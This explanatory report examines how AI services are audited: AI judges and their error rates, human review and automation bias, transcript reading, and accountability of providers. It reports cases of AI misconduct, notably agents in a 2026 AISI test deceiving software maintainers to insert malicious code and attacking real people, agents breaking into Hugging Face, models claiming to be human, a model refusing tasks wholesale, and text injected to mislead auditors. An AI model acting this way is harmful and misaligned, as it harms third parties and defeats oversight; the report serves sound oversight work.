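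Treating a refusal as an alarm is a sensible precaution when someone can investigate, but the refusal isn't evidence of what the agent did. Refusals can also limit which models are usable as auditors. Egler and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 because the more capable Claude Opus 4 would not handle the dangerous material, and Meridian Labs warns that providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests. A testing body may therefore need an AI company's permission to use its model as an auditor, even when auditing that company's own service.

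The rates in Zhang's study may not hold elsewhere. The researchers used only runs on which a rule-based check and an AI judge had already agreed, which removed the borderline cases a real reviewer would face. On another set of runs, the cheaper method wrongly flagged 24.2% of the safe ones. More than half of the test runs were harmful, far more than would be normal for a working service. If one run in 100 were harmful, about 11% of the cheaper method's alarms would be correct, compared with about 7% of the alarms from checking every action.

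Rule-based software can also label transcripts without a language model. It applies the same rules every time and doesn't favour any developer's model. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) examined how well such labels describe what happened. They gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. One rule labelled a result as verified if the agent ran the same calculation again.

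Agents often ignored a wrong result and carried on with the right number, which the rule recorded as no verification. When agents stuck in a loop repeated calculations without purpose, the rule recorded that they had verified their work. The rule's label matched a human reviewer's in 67 of 81 transcripts, but labelling every transcript "no" would have matched more, because most of the 81 contained no verification. The rule scored 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when perfect.

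Two people who labelled a random sample without seeing the software's labels also had an agreement of only 0.29 with each other, so the problem was partly that "verified" is vague. A rule that checked whether the final answer was correct agreed with the two people every time. For a refund agent, a rule can reliably check the payment and whether the identity check came first. A human reviewer has to judge whether the agent was "careful", and two reviewers may well disagree.

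Adeniji and colleagues also found that good habits on one task may not carry over to another. Three models often redid a faulty calculation in the arithmetic problems, but none did so in a chemistry task, where the numbers were too awkward to check quickly. When a database returned a wrong value, agents used it in 681 of the 702 cases where the researchers could tell whether they had. A reviewer that sees an agent double-check simple sums therefore has little reason to assume that the agent also double-checks a customer's order history.

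### Shared errors, biased judges and unexpected faults

A judge may share the target's mistakes. Language models learn from much of the same text, so if the target gives an outdated tax threshold, the judge may have learned the same one and mark the answer as correct. Using judges from several developers should help, but less than their number suggests. If the five models in Tu and colleagues' study had missed faults independently, together they should have found about 95% of the 24 faults. They found 83%, which suggests that the models often missed the same ones. Giving the judge an up-to-date reference answer is a better protection, because the judge then has to compare two texts instead of relying on what it learned in training.

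There is some evidence that AI judges favour their own developer's models. In the Petri pilot, GPT-5 gave milder scores than the other judges to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, all OpenAI models, but agreed with them more closely about other models. Anthropic calls this evidence slight, and GPT-5 may have been right while the other judges were too harsh on OpenAI's models. Tests with planted faults could settle this, because the researchers would know the correct verdict. Until then, a testing body can choose a judge from a company with no model in the test, or publish each judge's scores separately.

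Companies can also test each other's products. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models, partly to find blind spots. But two competitors can have the same blind spot, or share an interest in not testing for something.

A judge may also score the same transcript differently each time. When Anthropic had a judge score the same transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85. Anthropic considers some variation useful in an exploratory search, because a bad transcript that one judge underrates may get a high score from another. In a formal audit, the variation could cause a shop to fail one test and pass the next with the same conversations. Averaging several scores reduces this problem. If single scores correlate at 0.8, averages of five should correlate at about 0.95. But averaging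 reduces only random variation, so it won't correct a judge's bias in favour of long answers.

A developer could also tune a model to score well with the judge. Petri's built-in seeds and scoring instructions are public, and Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Even without intending to cheat, a company that keeps fixing whatever the judge flags will raise its scores faster than it improves its models' behaviour in situations the tests don't cover. A testing body can respond by keeping its own seeds secret, changing judges periodically, and checking some results against facts outside the conversation, such as the shop's payment records, which an agent's persuasive message doesn't change.

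Egler and colleagues warn that attackers could also try to mislead the auditor by adding text to the training examples, telling it that everything is harmless and that it should ignore signs to the contrary. Their attempts to distract the auditor failed, but an attacker would have more reason to keep trying.

The hardest faults to find are those nobody thought to look for. Petri still relies on people for its best ideas, because current models are poor at inventing realistic situations, though good at producing variations. Broad searches sometimes find unexpected behaviour, as when Anthropic's searching agent found that Claude 4 models tended to drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. Real complaints are another source of ideas. If customers report that a refund agent stops answering when they mention a solicitor, a tester can turn that into a seed and have the auditor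 try a hundred variations.

Testers can measure how well an auditor searches by planting faults, but only for the kinds of faults they thought to plant. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs made no effort to hide, and the researchers expect auditing to be harder with models that conceal their aims or recognise a test. An auditor that finds nine of ten planted faults can find faults like those, but the service may still have many others.

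### How far to rely on automation

A testing body can let an AI judge grade most of a service's replies if the criteria are narrow and the body has measured how often the judge wrongly passes or fails that service's replies in each language its customers use. Ordinary software should check anything with an exact answer, such as a sum or a date. When a service is close to its pass mark, people need to confirm the failures, because the judge's errors can decide whether the service passes.

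Searching by conversation is most useful for producing leads. A transcript in which a model lies about a payment is evidence no matter which model wrote the customer's messages, and a tester can repeat the conversation with the real service to see whether the same thing happens. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, especially if the auditor had only the public interface and somebody wanted to hide the fault. A testing body shouldn't certify a service as free of tampering because such a search found nothing.

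The measured rates are good enough for deciding which transcripts people read first, but not for justifying a penalty. Automatically blocking an agent's next action is easier to justify if the action would be hard to undo, such as a large payment, and someone can quickly lift the block. Since the automated reviewer also misses some harmful runs, people should read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag.

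## What human oversight does an automated audit need?

Software can send a shop's AI refund agent thousands of requests and have an AI judge mark the replies overnight. People still have to decide what the audit is for, notice when the judge is wrong and take responsibility for the result. They can do some of this work on a sample of cases, but they have to do the rest every time because a single mistake could spoil the whole audit or harm someone outside it.

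| Stage | What people decide | Every case or a sample? |
|---|---|---|
| Question and criteria | What the service must do, and what counts as an error | Every criterion |
| Test environment | What the software under test can reach, and whether its tasks are possible | Every environment, and again for each new model |
| AI judge | Whether its verdicts match people's | A random sample |
| Transcripts | What happened, and why | A random sample, plus every case that could change the conclusion |
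| Disputed cases | Which reading of the criteria is right | Every dispute |
| Runs in progress | Whether to stop | Every run |
| Conclusion | Whether the evidence supports it | Every conclusion |

### Criteria and test environment

A wrong criterion makes thousands of verdicts wrong in the same way, and having people review more of them won't reveal the error if they use the same criterion. An AI model can draft the criteria, but someone who knows the shop's terms and consumer law should approve each one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to decide why they are running an evaluation before they choose one, and to justify the use of automated marking separately. If it is unclear whether an AI judge can tell that an explanation would mislead a customer, for example, someone should find out before the audit relies on that judge.

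Early replies often show that the criteria need changing. The network accepts this but wants testers to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the testers fixed a bad criterion or removed one that the service was failing.

Whoever approves the test environment should ask what the agent could do if it ignored its instructions. For example, a refund agent might be able to email real customers even though none of its tasks involves contacting them. The approver also needs to check that the agent can complete each task by permitted means, and to repeat the approval for each more capable model.

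### The July 2026 incident

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) did not repeat its approval in time. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks by testing seven models on them in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

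AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, as was common practice in such tests. The agents therefore did not break out of the test when they went online. No monitor watched this evaluation as it ran, and nobody had told the agents to limit their internet use or not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

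The faulty instructions explain only part of what happened, since agents behaved the same way in some runs with complete instructions. Clearer limits might not have been enough. In follow-up experiments, AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). The model sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. A testing body should still write down what an agent may not do, but someone has to check that the agent complies.

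The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff began reading the agent's records within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They had the authority to stop the test, but for up to three days they hadn't known about the unsanctioned actions.

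Reading a sample of transcripts could not have replaced a monitor. Someone who read 10 randomly chosen transcripts out of the 122 would have had a 41% chance of seeing none of the 10 affected runs. Even if the sample had included an affected run, the reader would have seen the agents' actions only after they had taken them.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run and reassessed how it designs them. It could then resume most of its testing. Staff now have to justify internet access each time instead of having it by default, and AISI promised extra checks that tasks are solvable by the intended route. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026)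 reports that AISI also searched about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations. AISI said it intended to have METR, an outside evaluation organisation, review the incident.

An automated monitor may have to act before a person can. After its own incidents in external tests, Anthropic added software that blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. The person can then work out what happened before allowing another run. Anthropic also claimed that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in AISI's test immediately. If so, tools that could catch it already existed, but AISI didn't have them.

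### Checking the judge against people

When software does the scoring, people need to check how often it is wrong. The network recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

Suppose an AI judge flags 12% of a refund agent's answers as wrong. People label a sample of the answers themselves, and find that the judge catches 80% of real errors and clears 95% of sound answers. The flags then have two sources. If the true error rate is p, the judge correctly flags 0.80p of all answers and wrongly flags 0.05(1 − p). Together these make up the 12%, so

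p = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%.

This is the same correction a tester would make using the judge's false positive rate, which is 5% here. The table shows what it implies for 3,000 answers.

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 224 | 56 | 280 |
| Sound answers | 136 | 2,584 | 2,720 |
| Total | 360 | 2,640 | 3,000 |

The judge overstates the agent's error rate, yet it also misses a fifth of the errors. If people read only the 360 flagged answers, they would confirm 224 errors and report an error rate of 7.5%, which is too low. They would not see the other 56 errors, so they could not measure how many the judge misses. People therefore also have to read a random sample of the answers the judge cleared. About one in 47 of those is wrong, so a reviewer has to read about 140 for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

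The labelled sample has to resemble the full set of answers, because the judge may be better at some kinds than others. Suppose the judge clears 97% of sound answers in English but only 87% in other languages, and a fifth of the sound answers are in other languages. It then clears 95% of sound answers overall. A tester who labels only English answers will put 97% into the formula and estimate the true error rate at 11.7% instead of 9.3%. The estimate can also be wrong if the sample contains too many simple requests or predates an update to the service or the judge.

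People should also label the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they see the verdicts and accept them all, the judge will appear to have assessed every answer correctly, and the formula will return 12%, the same as the uncorrected figure.

A small sample of human labels makes the estimate imprecise. Among 400 answers chosen at random, people would find about 37 errors, so the measured 80% of errors that the judge catches could be off by 13 points. The measured 95% of sound answers that it clears could be off by only about two points, but this uncertainty matters more because sound answers are much more common. The true error rate is 6.8% if the judge clears 93% of sound answers, and 11.7% if it clears 97%.

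With 400 labels, the formula has a margin of error of a little over three points. Ignoring the judge and counting the errors among the 400 is slightly better, with a margin just under three points. When the labels come from the answers under audit, the tester can reduce the margin to about two points by weighting the error rate in each group by the group's share of all answers. People find errors in about 62% of the flagged answers, which are 12% of the total, and in 2.1% of the cleared ones, which are 88%, so the estimate is again 9.3%. The formula is most useful later, when the tester has no fresh labels. If the judge flags 15% of the next month's answers, for example, the tester can estimate the new error rate from the old labels, as long as neither the judge nor the mix of requests has changed.

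### Settling disputed cases

The accuracy of the labels depends on the people who make them, so two people should label each sampled answer independently. A third person who knows the relevant consumer law or the customer's language should settle any disagreements. If the first two disagree often, the criterion is probably vague, as "verified" was in the study by Adeniji and colleagues. The testers then need to rewrite the criterion and relabel every affected answer, including those on which both people agreed, because those labels may be just as doubtful.

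The provider may also dispute a verdict. For instance, a shop could show that a refund that looked wrong was correct because of a special offer. The provider should be able to submit such evidence, but the testing body has to make the decision.

A few disputed answers can decide the result when a service is close to its pass mark. Suppose 3 of 1,000 answers are clearly wrong and people can't agree on 6 more. The service's accuracy is 99.7% if those 6 were right and 99.1% if they were wrong, so they determine whether it meets a pass mark of 99.5%. The testers should not accept the judge's verdict just to avoid a dispute, and the report should give both figures and explain how they decided.

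### Reading transcripts

Agents that get the same score can behave very differently. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that one may take more disruptive actions than another or misreport its progress more often. People have to read transcripts to find this out, but they can't read them all. In 2025 AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models that had each tried 71 hacking puzzles ten times. Many of the transcripts contained more than 10,000 words. If that were the average length, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

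Staff began by reading a sample of failed attempts at ten puzzles and noting anything odd. They then used programs to measure features of the full set, such as transcript length and how often the agent used its tools. They also had a language model search a smaller set for particular kinds of statement. Starting with people made sense because a program can count refusals only after someone has thought to look for them.

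One model failed many puzzles because it refused to try them. In about 30% of its transcripts, nearly every message was a version of the same apology. It usually sent these apologies through the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI therefore couldn't tell how many of those puzzles the model could solve. In 31% of another model's transcripts, staff found warnings that the task might break the developer's usage policy. Three other models tended to give up on hard puzzles and write long summaries or ask for help from a user who wasn't there.

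Something similar could happen in a test of a refund agent. If a filter blocks the test customers' requests, the agent will get a low score without calculating any refunds, and the shop could waste weeks improving the agent's arithmetic.

AISI acknowledges that its review was only a rough check. The readers had no fixed procedure for recording what they saw, and they did not choose a sample that could show how common a fault was in the full set. Staff spot-checked the language model's search but did not measure its error rate. They ran it on only part of the set, and searching 90 failed attempts cost about £30 for each kind of statement. Searching all 6,390 transcripts at that price would have cost about £2,100 per statement, which is much less than paying someone for two years but too much to search for every kind of statement.

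A testing body can sample ordinary transcripts in the same way, if the sample is random. Reading 300 gives a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one run in 100. The body should read every transcript behind its most serious findings. If the report will state that an agent revealed a customer's address, someone has to read that whole transcript and confirm that the address was real and that the agent, not the test software, revealed it. AISI recommends that evaluators publish the results of such checks along with their scores.

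An AI assistant may help people find errors when time is limited. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested this with a research paper that an AI system had written about its own work. They planted errors in the paper and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers had the paper and the computer code. The other four also had the full records of the research and an audit agent, an AI system that could answer questions about those records and rerun analyses.

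The reviewers with the audit agent submitted 33 findings, 14 of which matched a planted error. The reviewers without it submitted 21, one of which matched. On average, each reviewer with the agent found 3.5 different planted errors, compared with 0.25 for each reviewer without it.

The paper's claim that people found 14 times as many errors with the agent depends on the single match in the other group. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the agent from that of the records, which only one group had. The records probably mattered a good deal. In a related test without human reviewers, an AI auditor had to identify claims that the researchers had altered. Its score fell from 0.965 to 0.268, where 1 is perfect, when they removed the records. Checking a research paper is also a different task from checking an AI service, though both involve comparing a claim with a long record.

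In one session, a reviewer avoided submitting a false finding only because they doubted the agent. The agent had reported a numerical error, and the reviewer questioned it by pointing to a figure in the paper. The agent then withdrew the claim because it had confused two different quantities.

### When human review becomes a formality

Many reviewers may accept an automated judge's verdicts without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias. A reviewer who has watched the judge get 50 cases right has good reason to trust it on the next one, and if she has another 200 to finish by the evening, she may approve them all. An audit could therefore have a person's approval at every stage but involve very little human judgement.

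AISI's own tests show signs of this. Open internet access began as a considered risk with weaker models and became a default that nobody reconsidered in time. When GPT-6 Astra asked in a simulation for permission to go beyond its task, an automated message told it to use its best judgement. These examples show that approval can become automatic, but they don't show how often reviewers accept a wrong verdict. That probably depends on the task and the workload, so a testing body needs to measure it among its own reviewers.

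Ordinary results won't show whether a reviewer is reading the answers. In the example above, about 98% of the answers that the judge cleared were sound, so a reviewer who approves all of them unread will be right about 98% of the time and will look both accurate and efficient.

American insurance regulators have drafted questions that could expose this kind of review. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the chief regulators of the US states, circulated a new draft of its guidance for examiners in November 2026. According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), examiners would consider whether an insurer's human reviewers have real authority to reverse, change or escalate a decision, and whether they actually do so and document it. Examiners would also ask whether reviewers are qualified to judge the AI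 tool, and whether evidence such as how often they override it shows that the review works. The draft pairs its questions with requests for documents, so that examiners needn't rely on the insurer's word.

The questions are optional and concern insurers' use of AI, not audits of AI services. But a testing body can apply the same conditions to its own staff and check each one.

The records should show whether reviewers have the authority to overturn verdicts and stop runs in practice. If a reviewer has never used that authority, the testing body should find out whether she has ever had reason to, and what happened to colleagues who used theirs. A reviewer who can approve a verdict with one click but needs a manager's consent and a written report to overturn it will probably approve some verdicts she doubts.

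The testing body can check reviewers' competence by having them judge a set of answers that specialists have already agreed on. A reviewer who knows software but not refund law may do well on payment errors and badly on misleading explanations, and should then review only payment errors.

Reviewers also need enough time, which Legal 500 does not list but which is the easiest condition to check. A 10,000-word transcript takes about 40 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a reviewer can read 12 in an eight-hour day. If the records show that she approved 60 in a day, she did not read them all. A testing body with 40 hours of reviewers' time will get much better evidence by having them read 60 such transcripts properly than by having them sign off on 600, even though 600 sounds more thorough.

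The override rate is informative only if the testing body knows roughly what it should be. In the example above, 38% of the judge's flags were false alarms, so a careful reviewer should overturn more than a third of them. If she upholds ten flags in a row, there is less than a 1% chance that all ten were correct. Upholding 100 cleared answers in a row is much less suspicious. Only about 2% of cleared answers are wrong, so 100 in a row would all be correct about 12% of the time.

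For rare errors like these, the testing body can plant wrong verdicts among the real ones. Reviewers should know about the practice but not which verdicts are planted, and someone must remove the planted verdicts before the results are calculated. If a reviewer overturns 16 of 20 planted verdicts, her estimated catch rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from 56% to 94%. A second person should check some of the real verdicts she overturns, since a reviewer who overturns everything would catch all 20.

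These measures don't guarantee good judgement. Reviewers can look for planted errors and miss other kinds, and a testing body that rewards a high override rate will get more overrides, whether or not they are right. But the measures can show when a review has become a formality, which a signature alone can't do.

### Signing the conclusion

A named person who did not design the test should sign the audit's conclusion. The insurance draft includes a similar question about whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who developed it. Before signing, the signer needs to see the judge's measured error rates and the number of human labels used to measure them, the disputed cases, the reviewers' override rates, and an account of any run that someone stopped.

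She also has to be free to refuse to sign, or to sign a narrower statement. If nobody labelled answers in Polish, she can't sign a statement that the agent handles refunds reliably for all the shop's customers. She may still be able to sign one that covers only customers who wrote in English and the version of the agent the shop was running in March.

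## How do test results hold a provider to account?

After testers sign a report that finds a fault in a shop's refund agent, the shop still has to accept responsibility, fix the fault and repay the customers it affected. Somebody also has to be able to make the shop do this if it refuses. Testers can check whether these arrangements work before anyone needs them, much as they check whether the agent refunds the right amount.

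### Five properties that testers can check

| Property | Test | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The service says it is an AI when someone asks | Ask the live service in many people's own words, in every language it offers | It claims to be a person or avoids the question |
| The provider can trace a decision | Pick 50 test conversations and ask the provider to explain each outcome from its logs | The logs contradict the testers' transcripts, or don't show which version replied |
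| A named party is responsible | Ask the shop, its supplier and the model's developer separately who must repair a given fault, then read the contracts | They name different parties, or nobody |
| Users can complain and get a correction | Complain about known errors as an ordinary customer, and time the reply and the repayment | Nobody replies, or the agent goes on making the same error |
| Published claims match behaviour | Turn each claim into a criterion and test it | The service falls short, or the claim is too vague to test |

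The tracing test works best if the shop doesn't know which conversations came from testers until the testers ask about them. If it can explain all 50, it can probably explain more than 94% of its agent's decisions. The explanation has to come from records the software made at the time, because an agent asked afterwards why it refused a refund will give a plausible answer that may not be true.

It can be hard to find out who is responsible even when the harm is obvious. An AI agent recently sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to an Associated Press story in La Nación. Anyone who receives such a message has to find out who runs the agent before they can demand an explanation, and knowing the model's name is little help if thousands of organisations use it.

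A shop may also refund everyone who complains and leave the fault unfixed, because refunds cost less than a repair. Testers should therefore repeat the original request some weeks after their complaint succeeds. Published claims are hard to check without figures. For example, the Government Digital Service says that GOV.UK Chat beats consumer assistants but gives no figures.

### RealityTest: does an AI admit to being one?

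The British AI Security Institute published a large test of the first property in June 2026. Its researchers began by asking 503 people in the UK whether they had ever been unsure if they were dealing with a person or an AI. *RealityTest* (2026) reports that 62.6% had. About nine in ten of those described a commercial setting, usually customer service.

The researchers then showed 784 people from 49 countries an unfinished conversation, asked what they would say next to find out whether the speaker was a machine, and collected 3,152 written or spoken replies in five languages. People asked directly in only 31% of the replies. In others, they asked whether the speaker was married, suggested a video call, or made a request meant to trick a machine into giving a recipe. More than a third of the replies contained no clear attempt to find out.

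The researchers gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, with instructions that didn't mention disclosure. They used only the direct questions, since a model that dodges those fails the lowest standard. An AI judge sorted the replies into clear admissions, evasions and claims to be human, and only clear admissions counted. On 305 replies that people had also labelled, agreement between the judge's labels and theirs was 0.895 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect.

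The 17 text models disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of cases, and the six speech models in 10% to 57%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate. Rates also differed widely between models from the same company, with GPT-4o at 13% and GPT-5.1 at 86%.

The wording of the question had a larger effect than the choice of model. Wording accounted for 37% of the variation in speech and 26% in text, while the model accounted for 10% and 18%. A tester who types "Are you an AI?" into a shop's chat window 1,000 times will therefore measure the response to that wording precisely but learn little about the response to other wordings.

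The researchers also changed the instructions given to the three best models of each kind. These six models identified themselves as AI in 75% to 91% of cases when they had no role, and in 52% to 78% when they had one. Adding one sentence that told them never to do so cut the range to 3% to 27%. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne found the same weakness in eight leading models, all of which hid that they were AI when the operator told them to. Seven claimed to be human without being told to when the task rewarded it.

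A developer's good score is weak evidence of how a shop's chatbot will behave, because the shop can change the model's behaviour with a single sentence in the chatbot's instructions. The tester has to question the live chatbot and, if it denies being an AI, read those instructions. If the instructions require it to lie, the shop or its supplier is responsible. Otherwise, the fault may be in the model, and the shop still has to decide whether to keep using it.

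AISI's *RealityTest*, a summary for general readers, notes that the EU's AI Act and a California law already require disclosure. But a failure in this test isn't necessarily a breach of the EU rule, because a clear notice above the chat window could satisfy the rule whatever the model says. Such a notice is less help to someone on the phone, and speech models scored lower on the test.

### Why the provider needs an audit too

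Testers can discover that a chatbot lies about being an AI by questioning it. They need access to the provider's records and staff to find out who wrote the instruction to lie, whether a colleague objected, and how many other chatbots have the same instruction.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors of leading AI developers should examine the company as a whole. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about one part of it. Suppose a supplier sells AI agents that handle refunds to 200 shops. An auditor may examine the best-known agent and miss a riskier version made for one customer. The supplier may change the filters after the audit. A model that behaves well in conversation may do harm once it can make payments. The supplier may also protect its public API but leave the model's weights where a thief could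 copy them and run the model without filters.

The paper recommends that auditors look at the company's AI systems, its computing hardware and its governance, meaning who decides what and under which rules. Governance also affects how far an auditor can trust the other evidence. For example, a safety report is weaker evidence if its author's bonus depended on releasing the product on time.

Auditing the provider makes sense for accountability, since only people and organisations can answer for a fault. But the audit should not replace tests of the service, because a provider with an excellent approval procedure can still approve an agent that gets one refund in ten wrong.

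### AI Assurance Levels

An auditor who has spent three weeks with a company can't know as much about it as one who has spent three years there, and the audit report should make that clear. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose.

| Level | Time and cost | Main evidence | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
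| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | API access, some internal documents, the company's own statements | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyber attack | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | A partial view of the model's workings, internal records, staff interviews, repeats of the company's tests | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its own release rules | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
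| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even if it tried to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

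The levels measure how confident the auditor is in its conclusions, not how safe the company is, so an audit could reach AAL-3 and still conclude that the safeguards are terrible. The paper notes that some other industries wouldn't call AAL-1 work an audit. AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors confirm that the model they examined is the one the public gets.

The scheme was not meant for shop chatbots, and even its cheapest level would cost more than many shops spend on them. A testing body can still borrow the practice of stating what a conclusion depends on. After using only the public chat window, it might report that the chatbot made two wrong refunds in 1,000 requests in March. After reading the logs and interviewing staff, it might also report on the shop's conduct, for example that the shop followed its approval procedure for the April update.

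Brundage and colleagues also propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that it lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

### From a failed test to a remedy

Suppose testers find that a shop's AI refund agent wrongly rejected 12 of 40 claims for goods damaged in delivery. They first tell the shop privately and set a deadline for fixing the agent, as they would with a security flaw.

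To repair the fault, the supplier corrects the agent for future customers, and the shop looks for past customers who lost money. If 5,000 people made such claims while the fault existed, and the agent treated them as it treated the testers, about 1,500 are owed a refund. The shop can find them only if it kept a record of each decision. Most will not have complained, because the agent told them, with apparent authority, that they had no claim.

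Testers then retest the agent with new disputes, as they would after a security fix. Even if it gets all 40 right, its true error rate on such claims could still be about 7%, so a fault this expensive justifies a retest larger than the original test.

The testing body should usually publish its results even when the shop has repaired everything, because customers who don't know they were wronged need to hear about it and other shops may have bought the same agent. If the shop misses the deadline, the testing body can publish anyway and report the missed deadline. When a company withholds evidence without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For example, a testing body could report that it has no basis for believing the shop's claim to have repaid everyone.

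A testing body without legal powers can go no further on its own, but it can pass its evidence to a regulator or to customers who want to sue. They may be able to get an order for repayment, a fine or the withdrawal of the service. The body then has to convince people who didn't see the tests, including the shop's lawyers, with its transcripts, dates and version numbers.

### Voluntary promises and legal duties

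In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to La Nación, his administration has not explained how it will monitor whether they do.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators and linked them to its promises under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine selected models, some unreleased, for signs that they covertly work against their developers, and will check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's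 researchers, but will also publish findings.

The evaluators may see source code, training data and internal records, far more than an ordinary customer or most governments can see. None of the work ITPro describes checks whether ChatGPT gives the public correct answers. OpenAI also chose the evaluators, and companies can limit or end such access. The agreements are a real improvement on a company assessing its own work, but they hold OpenAI to account only while it cooperates.

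A company must meet its legal duties even after it loses interest in them. Under the EU's AI Act, a large provider whose chatbot leaves people unaware that they are dealing with an AI can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The same limits apply to developers of general-purpose models that break their duties or refuse the Commission access. The fines go to public funds, so a customer who lost a refund still has to claim it from the shop.

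Laws also leave gaps. Brundage and colleagues compared the risks that different rules cover and found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both aimed at the most advanced developers, fully cover the theft of models and data but only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour. They leave out harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models fully covers all of these risks except harms of that last kind.

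California also went to court, suing OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and blamed a company culture that put growth before safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations, but they illustrate why records of decisions matter, because testing a model can't establish what a company's managers prioritized.

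### What to publish and what to withhold

A published result lets customers compare services and other testers find mistakes. It can also teach people how to attack a service. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends being as open as possible by default. Evaluators should at least explain a test's purpose and method, identify the exact version and settings, state the result's limits, and disclose any conflict of interest.

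The guidance makes exceptions for test questions that developers could train on, details that would help attackers, and dangerous material such as questions about making weapons. It suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as other government institutes, and the system's developer or owner.

Suppose a forged message from the manager makes the refund agent pay a stranger. The shop needs the exact wording to repair the fault. Another institute may also need it, under controls, to check whether other agents have the same weakness. The public can learn that the attack worked in 12 of 400 attempts, on which version, and whether the shop has repaired it. By contrast, there is rarely a safety reason to hide any part of an ordinary mistake about refund terms once testers have removed personal details.

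A company may call a result too dangerous to publish when it is only embarrassing, and a testing body may make the same claim to hide a badly designed test. The testing body, not the provider, should therefore decide what to withhold and record why. ISED recommends that evaluators who keep a set of questions secret explain how they built and checked it, with invented examples if possible.

*RealityTest* shows that deciding what test material to publish can be hard even when the material is harmless. The institute published all 1,956 written questions, so anyone can repeat the test, but it gives the 1,196 voice recordings only to researchers it approves. If a model scores 95% next year, it may have become more honest, or its developer may have trained it on the published questions. For this reason, ISED advises keeping a large share of a test set private, though evaluators disagree about how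 large.

### Who holds the testing body to account?

The American centre, CAISI, used to publish its assessments of AI models. In June 2026 officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing them while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The centre continued to test models for the government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes this as one of a series of interventions. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, and in May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about testing agreements with three companies.

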